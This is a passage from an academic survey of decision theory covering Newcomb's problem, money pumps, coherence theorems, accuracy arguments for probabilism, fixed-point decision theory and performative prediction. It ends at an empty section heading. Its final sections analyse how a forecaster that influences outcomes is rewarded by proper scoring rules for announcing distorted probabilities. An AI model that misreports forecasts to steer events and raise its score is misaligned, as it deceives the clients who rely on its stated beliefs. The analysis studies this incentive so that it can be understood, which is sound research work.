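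### When someone can predict the choice

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem Newcomblike if the agent's action is evidence about parts of the world that the action does not affect.

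If the predictor is right with probability R, an evidential decision theorist expects R million dollars from taking one box and (1 − R) million dollars plus $1,000 from taking both, and so prefers one box whenever R is above 0.5005. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

Evidential decision theorists usually end up richer in Newcomb's problem, but this has not persuaded their opponents. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends the standard causalist answer, that the predictor rewards people for being irrational and a rational person can only make the best of whatever is in the boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor slightly better than chance could exist today, using statistical patterns in facts about people, and that taking both boxes is plainly right with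 such a predictor. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. The person choosing could then be the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even a causal decision theorist should take only one box.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that an agent that thinks it equally likely to be the simulation or the original expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more by taking one box than by taking two. They also prove that in many other problems, suitable beliefs about being simulated can make causal decision theory compatible with the policy that is best when chosen in advance, if the environment's response to the policy is smooth enough. When the response jumps, in some cases no reasonable beliefs of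 this kind are enough.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist misses out on a large prize but loses no money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a case where one voluntarily loses money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

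Whichever box the buyer takes contains money with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average and the buyer loses $0.25 on average. An evidential decision theorist therefore declines. A causal decision theorist starts with probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂ that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. The causal decision theorist expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, a gain of at least $0.50, and buys it. Immediately after paying, the buyer knows that the box is probably empty.

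A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller predicts the buyer's choice on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit to declining on Tuesday, and on Monday he predicts his Tuesday choice as he would predict anyone else's, so he expects to lose $0.25 if the sale goes ahead. He pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

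### Can the causal decision theorist refuse the loss?

The seller needs very little accuracy to profit, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a causal decision theorist well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer will still expect at least one box to be worth $1.05 or more, and the seller will make about 5 cents per sale on average. Human players of rock-paper-scissors are predictable enough for the seller to profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. The objection is weakest for the agents that alignment researchers care about, because a deterministic computer program is perfectly predictable to a seller who has read its code.

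A buyer does better by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller can't predict, which gives an even chance of finding $3 and an expected profit of $0.50. However, under causal decision theory, tossing the coin is never strictly better than picking a box, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the buyer will toss it. The seller can also watch for coins and empty both boxes if she sees one.

Besides high expected utility, some causal decision theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, which means it is a fixed point that still looks best once the agent knows it will make that choice. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. A buyer who expects to take the first box should prefer the second, and one who expects to take neither should think both are probably full and so prefer to take one. An even coin toss is ratifiable if the seller can't respond to it, but no choice is ratifiable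 if she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss.

Another proposal is that the agent follow on Tuesday the plan it would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the certain loss, but not the expected loss when there is only one decision. It also makes later choices depend on trivial earlier ones. Suppose a predictor examines an agent on Friday. The agent would take one box on Saturday if it had decided on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, but two boxes if it had no decision to make on Thursday.

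The most promising modification in the paper uses several probability distributions and judges each option by the one under which it does worst. Each box is probably empty under some distribution, so the buyer declines both. This agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so adds $1,000 under every distribution. However, the modification gives up the idea that a rational agent has one probability for each state.

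A defender can also accept the losses but deny that they matter, since evidential decision theorists contradict their own earlier plans too. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, they would pay in advance to commit to taking one, then take two once they see the money. Demski, who made a similar betting argument against causal decision theory, was unsure how much such arguments should count. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in Newcomb's problem the agent loses control over the prediction or sees the contents between the plan and the choice, while nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Their case is hard to dismiss for an agent whose code others can read, because anyone who can predict the agent has a reason to make it such an offer. It doesn't show that evidential decision theory is right, since the agent with several distributions also avoids the loss, as do agents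 that use functional decision theory. Under this rival theory, set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), agents take one box in Newcomb's problem without treating every correlation as a reason to act.

### Does any theorem show that agents must be coherent?

A separate dispute is whether an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid losses, and it would arise even if the agent's acts did not change the odds. The usual argument that it must is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off overall. One of Titelbaum's students preferred eating out to cooking, a friend's dinner to eating out, and his own cooking to the friend's. He could pay a little for each switch and end up cooking for himself again, with less money.

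*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, 2023) points out that the theorems cited in coherence arguments do not show what people take them to show. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker don't mention losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Other theorems show that a bettor whose credences break the laws of probability can be made to lose for certain, but these constrain beliefs, not preferences.

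The argument then depends on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. This is a preferential gap. If the agent were indifferent, any small bonus would make it prefer the egg. Now suppose the agent turns down the egg with the dollar for a later choice between the album and the egg alone, and then takes the egg. It has lost a dollar for nothing, but its preferences didn't require it to. It can adopt a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down, which would lead it to take the album instead. Thornley shows that this policy protects against every money pump for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it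 can predict its own later choices.

Defenders of coherence can cite a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson, which gives money pumps for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Thornley replies that the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences. A defender might also object that the policy makes choices depend on options that are no longer available, when only what lies ahead should matter. That objection has some force as a claim about rationality but less as a prediction about AI, because an advanced system could follow the policy even if philosophers judged it irrational.

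The coherence argument can also be made more modestly, as a claim about a tendency rather than a theorem. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes a pressure of unknown strength towards coherence. The pressure changes an agent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, sees the loss as a reason to change and is able to alter its preferences. Thornley's objection does not refute this version, but it removes one source of the pressure, since an agent with gaps in its preferences and a sensible policy loses nothing by having those gaps.

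An agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still choose a dominated act. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* proves this for a world with states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In such a world, the axioms force each state to have probability zero, although all the states together have probability one. If one act has the same utility in every state, and a second act improves on it by 1/n in state n, then the second act is better in every state. But for any N, the first N states together have probability zero, and the improvement in every later state is less than 1/N. The gain in expected utility is therefore zero, and the agent is indifferent between the two acts. The problem goes away if probabilities must add up across infinitely many states, as they do in most of modern probability theory, but then Savage's agent can no longer rank every conceivable act.

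### What a coherence argument can still claim

Coherence arguments assume that an agent's acts don't influence which state occurs, and this limits them even for an agent that has complete preferences and avoids bad trades. When its acts do change the odds, such an agent may rightly choose an act that is worse than another in every state. Suppose an auditor watches a system pay the gang and tries to infer its beliefs, using "damage" and "no damage" as states. If paying doesn't affect the probability of damage, no probability makes paying worthwhile. The auditor may therefore conclude that the system is irrational or likes giving money to gangs, when it is paying because that makes damage less likely.

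Much of the argument still holds if it is applied to policies. Suppose that each policy leads to a lottery over outcomes, with odds that already account for everyone's response to the policy. If the system's preferences over such lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, the theorem still applies, and the system ranks its policies by expected utility. It need not choose each act by expected utility, as in the two-action game from Bell and colleagues.

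The lotteries must be the ones that the policies produce, which is easy to get wrong when a system randomises. In the box sale, always buying the first box is worth −$0.25, and so is always buying the second. Choosing between them with a coin that the seller can't predict is worth $0.50, whereas an even lottery between the two policies' results would be worth −$0.25. A system can rank the coin toss above both fixed choices without violating independence, because tossing the coin changes the chance that the chosen box contains money.

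Any pressure towards coherence also acts on an agent's policy. Sellers who can predict agents' choices will seek out those that buy boxes and avoid those known to decline, so an agent's losses depend on its reputation as well as its trades. An alignment researcher may still expect a capable system to stop losing money in ways it can detect and correct. Predicting what it will do in a particular case also requires knowing who can anticipate it and how they respond. Coherence alone also doesn't reveal the system's goals because, as AI Impacts notes, every history of behaviour fits some utility function.

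## Must beliefs obey the laws of probability when holding them changes the facts?

Philosophers apply a standard of coherence to beliefs as well as to preferences. Probabilism is the view that rational credences, or degrees of belief, obey the laws of probability, and credences that do are called coherent. A credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. The traditional defence of probabilism is the betting argument, that someone with incoherent credences will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) objected that this shows only that incoherence is imprudent. He argued instead that incoherent credences are further from the truth than they need to be. His argument assumes that holding a credence does not affect the facts it is about.

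### The accuracy argument

The argument needs a measure of distance from the truth. A common choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist George Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It adds up the squared loss on each proposition, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. (Some versions take the average instead of the sum, which makes no difference to the comparisons here.)

| Credences in rain and no rain | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry |
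|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The coherent pair has the lower loss in both columns. A graph shows why. Each pair is a point, with the credence in rain on the horizontal axis and the credence in no rain on the vertical axis. The truth is the corner (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it stays dry. Coherent pairs lie on the straight line between those corners. The point (0.6, 0.2) is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.7, 0.3). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to that nearest point reduces the squared distance to each corner by the same amount, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

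The result is much more general than this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states it for any finite set of propositions and any continuous measure of accuracy under which each coherent set of credences has the highest expected accuracy, calculated using those same credences. For every incoherent set, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible world. No set of credences is more accurate than a coherent one in every possible world.

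Deriving probabilism from this theorem requires the further premise that nobody should hold credences when others would be more accurate in every world. This is dominance reasoning, which failed in the shopkeeper's case with the gang. Each column of the table keeps the weather fixed while the credences change. That is fine for rain, but if moving a credence from 0.6 to 0.7 could turn a wet day into a dry one, comparing numbers within a column would no longer show which credences leave a person closer to the truth.

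### A proposition that is true only when doubted

In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that incoherent credences can be rational, using cases in which a person's credence in a proposition affects whether it is true. An example is the proposition P, which says "my credence in P is below 0.5".

| Credences in P and not-P | Loss if P is true | Loss if P is false | What P then is | Actual loss |
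|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | False | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | True | 1.125 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.5 |

Joyce's theorem supplies the coherent pair in the middle row as an improvement on the incoherent pair above it. Its loss is lower by 0.125 whether P is true or false. But anyone who switches to it makes P true and ends up with more than four times their original loss. Other coherent pairs don't help either. With credence x in P and 1 − x in not-P, the loss is 2x² when x is at least 0.5 and 2(1 − x)² when x is lower, so it never falls below 0.5.

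The problem can arise without self-reference. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* gives a version in which a person will manage a handstand only if they don't consider success more likely than failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind reader who controls whether X is true. He makes X true for anyone who holds the incoherent pair of credences 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X. For everyone else, he makes X false if their credence in X is above 0.5, and true otherwise. The incoherent pair has a loss of 0.05, while every other pair has a loss of at least 0.25.

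According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, another leading defender of the accuracy argument, have both accepted that the favoured pair is the only rational one in this case. They keep the argument for beliefs that don't influence the facts and replace its dominance principle for beliefs that do. This is a large concession, because it makes probabilism depend on the assumption that beliefs don't influence the facts.

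It isn't obvious that Caie's case requires incoherent beliefs, though. A person with credence 0.5 in P and 1 in not-P is certain that P is false but also half believes P. Carr thinks such cases have no attractive option. The coherent believer's credences are unstable, because anyone who notices that their credence in P is 0.5 can infer that P is false, and the incoherent believer has beliefs that most people would call irrational. The incoherent beliefs score better for accuracy here, but neither option is clearly more intuitive.

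### Emily and the children

Also in 2013, Hilary Greaves found a case where intuition is much clearer. Konek and Levinstein quote it in full in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x.

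Suppose Emily trusts her eyes and is certain that there is a child in front of her, so x = 1. Each of the ten then has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence about each is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 for each and 2.5 in total. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, that false belief adds a loss of 1, but all ten are sure to come out and she can be certain that they will, so her total loss is 1. For credences in between, the expected loss is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1.

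With n children in the summerhouse, believing the plain fact gives a total inaccuracy of n/4, while denying it gives 1, so denial is more accurate overall when n is greater than four. These numbers are specific to the Brier score, but Konek and Levinstein point out that for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a similar case in which denying a plain fact improves overall accuracy.

Both of Emily's options are coherent, so probabilism doesn't require her to refuse the bribe. Taking it would violate the more basic requirement to believe what the evidence plainly supports. But if rational belief is whatever best serves accuracy, denying that the child is there seems rational.

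Greaves compared epistemic versions of evidential and causal decision theory, in which the acts are credences and only accuracy has value. The two theories disagree in some cases, including one in which Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague is very good at predicting Charlie's beliefs, and the more firmly he expected her to think him guilty, the more likely he was to scramble the office files. Charlie has now read the files. If they contain enough claims, the evidential theory recommends that she believe him innocent, because that belief is a sign that the files are sound, and the gain in accuracy about their claims outweighs one mistake about his guilt. The causal theory gives the sensible answer that she should believe him guilty, because her beliefs now cannot change whether the files were scrambled.

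Switching to the causal theory doesn't help Emily, since her credence causes the children to come out or stay in. Greaves concluded that taking the bribe is rational on any plausible theory that makes accuracy the sole aim of belief.

### Judging the belief or the act of adopting it

One reply, which Joyce made to Caie, is that accuracy can be used to judge both the act of adopting credences and the state of belief that results. Carr reports Joyce's analogy of a causal decision theorist who is offered a pill that will make them take only one box in Newcomb's problem. They should swallow it, but they will still be choosing irrationally when they later take one box. Similarly, adopting an incoherent pair of credences might be a good act that results in a bad state of belief.

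Konek and Levinstein build a full theory on this distinction. In an example they take from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they are good to the extent that they fit the world, while an act is good to the extent that it brings about what the agent wants. A belief that causes itself to be true is valuable once it is true, but it is no more valuable for having caused this.

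Suppose Emily takes the bribe. She is now certain that there is no child in front of her and that all ten others will come out. She also knows that being certain that the child is there and that the other ten will come out would fit the world better than her own beliefs do. On Konek and Levinstein's account, this makes her beliefs irrational, even though adopting them was the best available act for someone who wanted only accuracy. If she did switch, each of the ten would have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected loss would rise from 1 to 5.

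Konek and Levinstein think their treatment extends to Caie's case. The fact that another pair fits the world better, whether P is true or false, would count against the pair 0.5 and 1. This preserves probabilism and explains why the bribe seems corrupt. But it also means that rational beliefs may be predictably less accurate than irrational ones. An honest Emily has an expected loss of 2.5 and knows how she could have reduced it to 1. Kurt Sylvan's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with theirs, makes this easier to accept by treating accuracy as something believers should respect rather than promote.

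### Was it ever dominance?

Carr argues that the distinction between states and acts fails for beliefs that make themselves true. In Carr's example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that the student's chance of doing a handstand will equal the student's credence in succeeding. This information favours neither success nor failure, so suppose the student's earlier credences imply a credence of 0.5 on learning it. If the credence and the chance are both n, the expected squared error is n(1 − n), which is 0.25 when n is 0.5 and 0 when n is 0 or 1. Causal and evidential theories therefore both rule out 0.5 and require certainty, either of success or of failure. A student who is certain of success is coherent and will be right, so the problem can't be that this state is a bad one.

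Greaves accepts the demand for certainty in a similar case, where a man about to leap over a chasm is more likely to succeed the more confident he is. Carr rejects it because a person might have good evidence, perhaps from a brain scan, that they tend to stay unsure in such situations, and rationality shouldn't require them to ignore that evidence. It would also be odd if the same evidence supported both full belief and full disbelief, but nothing in between.

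Carr argues that "dominance" in the accuracy argument differs from dominance in ordinary decision theory, where one scores an act by what happens if somebody performs it. Joyce's argument scores each set of credences at every world, including worlds where nobody holds them. The formula for expected accuracy does the same. The student knows that certainty of success would be perfectly accurate. But since the student's present credence is 0.5, the formula gives certainty an expected loss of 0.5, because it counts worlds where the handstand fails, even though the student isn't certain of success in any of them.

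A defender of the accuracy argument could answer that it covers every logically possible world, and that a standard based on logic alone needs no further justification. Carr replies that some beliefs affect their own accuracy as a matter of logic. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.7 in rain but is only half sure of having that credence. Being certain of it would make the person more accurate in every possible world. Yet the doubt is coherent, so the accuracy argument permits it. Ordinary dominance would forbid the doubt, but then nobody could rationally question their own introspection, which seems too strong.

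Carr keeps probabilism but gives up the claim that it follows from the aim of having true beliefs, so probabilism needs some other justification. Konek and Levinstein's detective example may provide this, since one can compare a possible record with the man's basket even if the detective never wrote that record. But this is an assessment of the record as an abstract object, and it remains unclear why someone who cares about the truth should care about that assessment when it conflicts with how accurate they would actually be.

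### Beliefs as fixed points

A more direct approach is to ask which credences a person could hold while knowing their effects. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber imagines a mind reader who measures someone's credence p in a proposition and then sets the proposition's chance to f(p). If the person knows f, knows that the measurement is happening now, and knows their own credence exactly, they can work out that the chance is f(p). David Lewis's Principal Principle requires a credence to match the known chance, so p must equal f(p), which makes it a fixed point of f.

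In the handstand case every credence is a fixed point, which agrees with Carr's view that 0.5 is permissible. Greaves considered a version of causal theory with the same result, in which a believer recalculates and adjusts until the credence stops changing. Caie's P has no fixed point, since f jumps from 1 to 0 at one half. Reaber calls this a theoretical dilemma, meaning that no attitude is rational. Reaber finds that the arguments that such dilemmas are strictly impossible all fail, but concludes that the dilemmas arise only for agents much more idealised than people.

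Carr challenges the fixed-point requirement with an example. Suppose that a credence of 0.79 would make the chance 0.79, while any other credence would make the chance differ from that credence by 0.5. The only fixed point is 0.79, but Carr sees no reason to think the evidence supports the proposition to exactly that degree. Reaber's proof still shows that a fully self-aware person couldn't hold any other credence without knowing it failed to match the chance. Whether Carr or Reaber is right about ordinary people depends largely on how well people know their own credences.

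The same kind of influence also undermines the theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility for someone who will act on it sensibly. Reaber imagines a mind reader who will kill a person whose credence in some proposition comes close to 0 or 1, and who offers to tell that person whether the proposition is true. The person should refuse this free evidence, because learning the answer would bring their credence close to 0 or 1.

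When f has several fixed points, the requirement doesn't determine what to believe. The usual Bayesian answer is to update one's earlier credences on the evidence, but this gives little guidance and may be circular, because how likely the proposition is depends on how the person will react to the evidence. Reaber considers rules such as taking the fixed point closest to one half. That rule gives no answer when two fixed points tie for closest, and it could conflict with what a person has learned from similar cases.

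### Choosing a belief for its effects

In Demski's fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which grew out of work with Scott Garrabrant and others, the agent starts with a rule b instead of a probability for each event. The rule takes any set of probabilities the agent might adopt and gives the probabilities that would then be correct. An ordinary prior is the special case in which b gives the same output for every input, meaning that the agent's beliefs have no influence. The agent may adopt only a fixed point of b, which is a set of probabilities that would be correct if adopted, and it chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

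Suppose the handstand student's chance of success is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the student's credence. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a student who wants to succeed should adopt 1. William James defended beliefs of this kind in 1896, in a passage that Carr quotes: "Believe, and you shall be right". FixDT is stricter than wishful thinking because it uses utility only to choose among beliefs that would be correct if held. It also gives the right answer for Emily. The child in front of her is there whatever she believes, so every fixed point includes certainty that the child is there, and she can't take the bribe.

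The agent's probabilities are always coherent, even in Caie's case. FixDT requires b to be continuous to guarantee a fixed point. The agent therefore has to treat the jump at 0.5 as a very steep slope, and it adopts a credence of about one half. This makes the agent slightly wrong about P, and Demski justifies the error as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge.

FixDT could also do without a separate list of actions. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident enough that it will, the robot can move by adopting that belief. But the robot would have to learn which of its beliefs have such effects, and this is a difficulty for the theory.

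Suppose the student gives some weight to the false hypothesis that the chance of a handstand is half the student's credence. The student's rule b is then a weighted average of the true and false hypotheses. If the false one has more than a fifth of the weight, b's only fixed point is 0, so the student adopts a credence of 0 and fails every time. Both hypotheses predict failure at that credence, so repeated failure is no evidence against the false one.

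As with the bank-run forecast, the outer fixed points are attracting and the middle one is repelling. At a credence of 0.9, the student succeeds about 97% of the time, which rewards any hypothesis that was pushing the credence up towards 1. We can therefore expect an agent that learns from outcomes to find attracting fixed points and miss repelling ones, even when a repelling one would be best.

Demski illustrates the danger with a news network that forecasts bank runs. Each week about 5% more runs happen than the network forecast, and each honest correction leads to more runs. The network could lower its forecasts by 10%, an idea from active inference, a theory of agency in which agents skew their predictions towards success. But the forecasts would then no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

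The natural way for an agent to learn f is to explore. The student could try a credence of 0.8 and see what happens. But FixDT forbids adopting a credence that the agent's own rule b implies is wrong, so the agent can test only fixed points it already believes in. One reply is that these tests also change b, which creates new believed fixed points to try. If the evidence shows that credences all around some region are pushed away from it, the agent can infer that the region contains a repelling fixed point and home in on it. Demski doubts that this knowledge would last, because a hypothesis that holds the agent at a repelling point makes no reliable gain in accuracy there, and a run of bad luck can eliminate its influence.

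Another reply is that every agent remains ignorant about things it never tries. Some strange ritual might bring about utopia, and we don't fault a theory of learning because agents who follow it will never find out. Demski grants the similarity. But the student's loss is harder to dismiss, because FixDT was designed to choose confidence that makes itself true.

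## Do scoring rules still reward honest forecasts?

An agent that follows FixDT adopts only beliefs it expects to be correct. But a paid forecaster can believe one probability and announce another, so the client has to make honesty worthwhile. A scoring rule can do this by basing the payment on the announced probability and what then happens. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits J. McCarthy with a general description, published in 1956, of the rules that reward honesty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the predicted event. Most later work assumes the same.

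### Why honesty normally pays

Write S(p, q) for the score a forecaster can expect from announcing p when the event's true probability is q. In this notation, a rule is proper if S(p, q) is never higher than S(q, q). It is strictly proper if every announcement other than q does worse. Two strictly proper rules are in wide use:

- The logarithmic rule pays log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. With the sign reversed, it is the loss that developers use to train language models.
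- The quadratic rule pays 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't. This is 1 minus the Brier score.

If the true probability is 0.6, announcing 0.6 earns an average score of 0.52 under the quadratic rule, announcing 0.7 earns 0.50, and announcing 1 earns 0.20.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, are the usual source for a description that covers all such rules. A rule for a yes/no event is strictly proper if and only if

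S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

for some strictly convex function G, meaning one whose graph always curves upwards, with slope g. Setting p = q shows that G(q) is the score an honest forecaster expects. For the quadratic rule G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at one half, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

The right-hand side of the formula is the height at q of the line that touches the graph of G at p. A convex curve lies above all such lines except where they touch it, so the line that is highest at q is the one that touches the curve at q. The best announcement is therefore p = q.

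This proof holds q fixed while p varies. If the true probability is instead a function f(p) of the announcement, changing p changes both the line and the point where we evaluate it, so the argument no longer works.

### Two pulls on the forecaster

Oesterheld and colleagues study a forecaster who knows the reaction function f and announces the p that maximises S(p, f(p)). The client doesn't know f. The table shows the quadratic rule applied to two reaction functions, each with 0.6 as its only fixed point.

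| Reaction function | Announcement | True probability | Squared error | Variance of outcome | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 + 0.2p | 0.600 (honest) | 0.600 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.5200 |
| 0.48 + 0.2p | 0.633 (best) | 0.607 | 0.0007 | 0.2386 | 0.5213 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.600 (honest) | 0.600 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.5200 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 1.000 (best) | 0.800 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.6000 |

Boeken and colleagues split the expected loss into the squared error, (p − q)², and the variance of the outcome, q(1 − q). The expected quadratic score is 1 minus twice their sum. The forecaster can reduce only the error when q is fixed, but when q depends on p, steering also raises the score, as it did with the biased coin. Here the forecaster steers by pushing q away from one half, which lowers the variance.

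In both cases, exaggerating slightly improves the expected score. With the first reaction function, raising the announcement from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the true probability to 0.602. The squared error is then only 0.00006, while the variance falls by 0.0004. The squared error grows faster as the exaggeration increases, and beyond 0.633 any further increase adds more error than it removes variance. With the second reaction function, the expected score rises in a straight line from 0.4 at p = 0 to 0.6 at p = 1, so the forecaster announces certainty about an event that then happens four times in five.

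Self-negating forecasts reverse the direction of the distortion. Suppose f(p) = 0.96 − 0.6p, whose fixed point is again 0.6. A forecaster who wants the event to be more likely must now understate its probability, so the best announcement is about 0.573, which makes the true probability about 0.616. The traffic service has no such incentive at its fixed point of one half, because the variance peaks there and small changes in q barely affect it.

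### A stake in the outcome

For any differentiable rule and reaction function, a best announcement strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p) / g′(p).

The left side is the misreport. On the right, f′(p) is the forecaster's influence, the change in the true probability per unit of change in the announcement. The slope g(p) is the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't, which is how much the forecaster stands to gain from the event. A forecaster who announces 0.6 under the quadratic rule receives 0.68 if the event happens and 0.28 if it doesn't, a stake of 0.4. The term g′(p) measures how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows, and under the quadratic rule it is 4 everywhere.

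*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), the blog post that grew into the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, compares the forecaster to a trader. Suppose a trader owns 100 contracts that each pay $1 if a candidate wins, and the candidate's chance is 60%. One more contract costs 62 cents, but buying it would create enough excitement to raise the chance to 61%. On average, the trader loses a cent on the new contract and gains a dollar on the old ones. Someone who infers the trader's beliefs from the price will overestimate the candidate's chances.

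### Could a better rule avoid this?

No strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is that one, but under which a different forecast has a higher expected score. The reaction function can even be a contraction, meaning that a change in the forecast changes the resulting probability by a smaller amount.

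The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true, f(p) = p. Since G is strictly convex, honest forecasts don't all get the same expected score. The quadratic rule gives 0.82 for an honest 0.9 and 0.52 for an honest 0.6. If every true probability then moves a tenth of the way towards 0.6, the only fixed point is 0.6. Announcing 0.9 now makes the true probability 0.87, so the forecast is slightly wrong, but its expected score is 0.772, which preserves most of its advantage over the honest forecast of 0.6.

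A second theorem concerns how common this is. At a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, the left side of the formula above is zero, so honest reporting can be optimal only if the influence or the stake is zero there too. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability of this is zero. The theorem does not establish how large the misreport is. It also excludes reactions with flat stretches, which are plausible in practice. For example, a city that responds only when a forecast crosses a cutoff doesn't react to small exaggerations far from the cutoff, so they bring no benefit.

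### How large is the error?

The formula implies that if f never changes faster than L per unit of p, the gap between announcement and truth is at most L times the largest value of |g/g′|. That value is 0.5 for the quadratic rule and about 0.22 for the logarithmic rule. With L = 0.2, a best announcement can be off by up to 10 percentage points under the quadratic rule and up to about 4.5 under the logarithmic rule.

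The logarithmic rule does better than the quadratic rule because a forecaster who announces 1 faces an infinite loss if the event doesn't happen. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the best announcement under the logarithmic rule is about 0.82, and the event's actual probability is then about 0.71. Under the quadratic rule, the best announcement is 1 and the actual probability is 0.8. The logarithmic rule reduces the error from 20 percentage points to about 11, though that is still as large as the bound allows.

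When L is below 1, the announcement also lies within (error)/(1 − L) of the only fixed point, but this bound is loose if L is close to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the reaction function equals 0.024 + 0.97p up to p = 0.8 and stays at 0.8 from there on. The only fixed point is 0.8, where the quadratic score is 0.68. Announcing 0 earns 0.952 and is wrong by only 2.4 percentage points, but it makes the event's true probability 0.024 instead of 0.8.

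Oesterheld and colleagues tested how tight the bounds are by computing the best announcements for straight-line reaction functions with slopes from 0 to 1 and fixed points across the whole range. For slopes up to one half, the worst error they found equaled the bound under both rules. For steeper slopes, it was smaller than the bound, partly because announcements must lie between 0 and 1 and partly because almost every forecast comes nearly true when f is close to f(p) = p.

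They then tried forecasts over five possible outcomes with the quadratic rule. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions and dropped 52 whose calculations ran for more than two minutes. The average distance between announcement and truth was 0.100, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. (Overstating one outcome by nine points and understating the other four by a little over two points each gives a distance of about 0.1.) The average distance between announcement and fixed point was 0.152.

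These errors are large, but few real forecasters have as much influence as the simulated ones. The published averages imply that L was about 0.56 in a typical run, so a change in the forecast could shift the true probabilities by more than half as much. A forecaster also has more to gain when one outcome is already the favourite, and the error correlated more strongly with the distance of the fixed point from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

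### Shrinking the error

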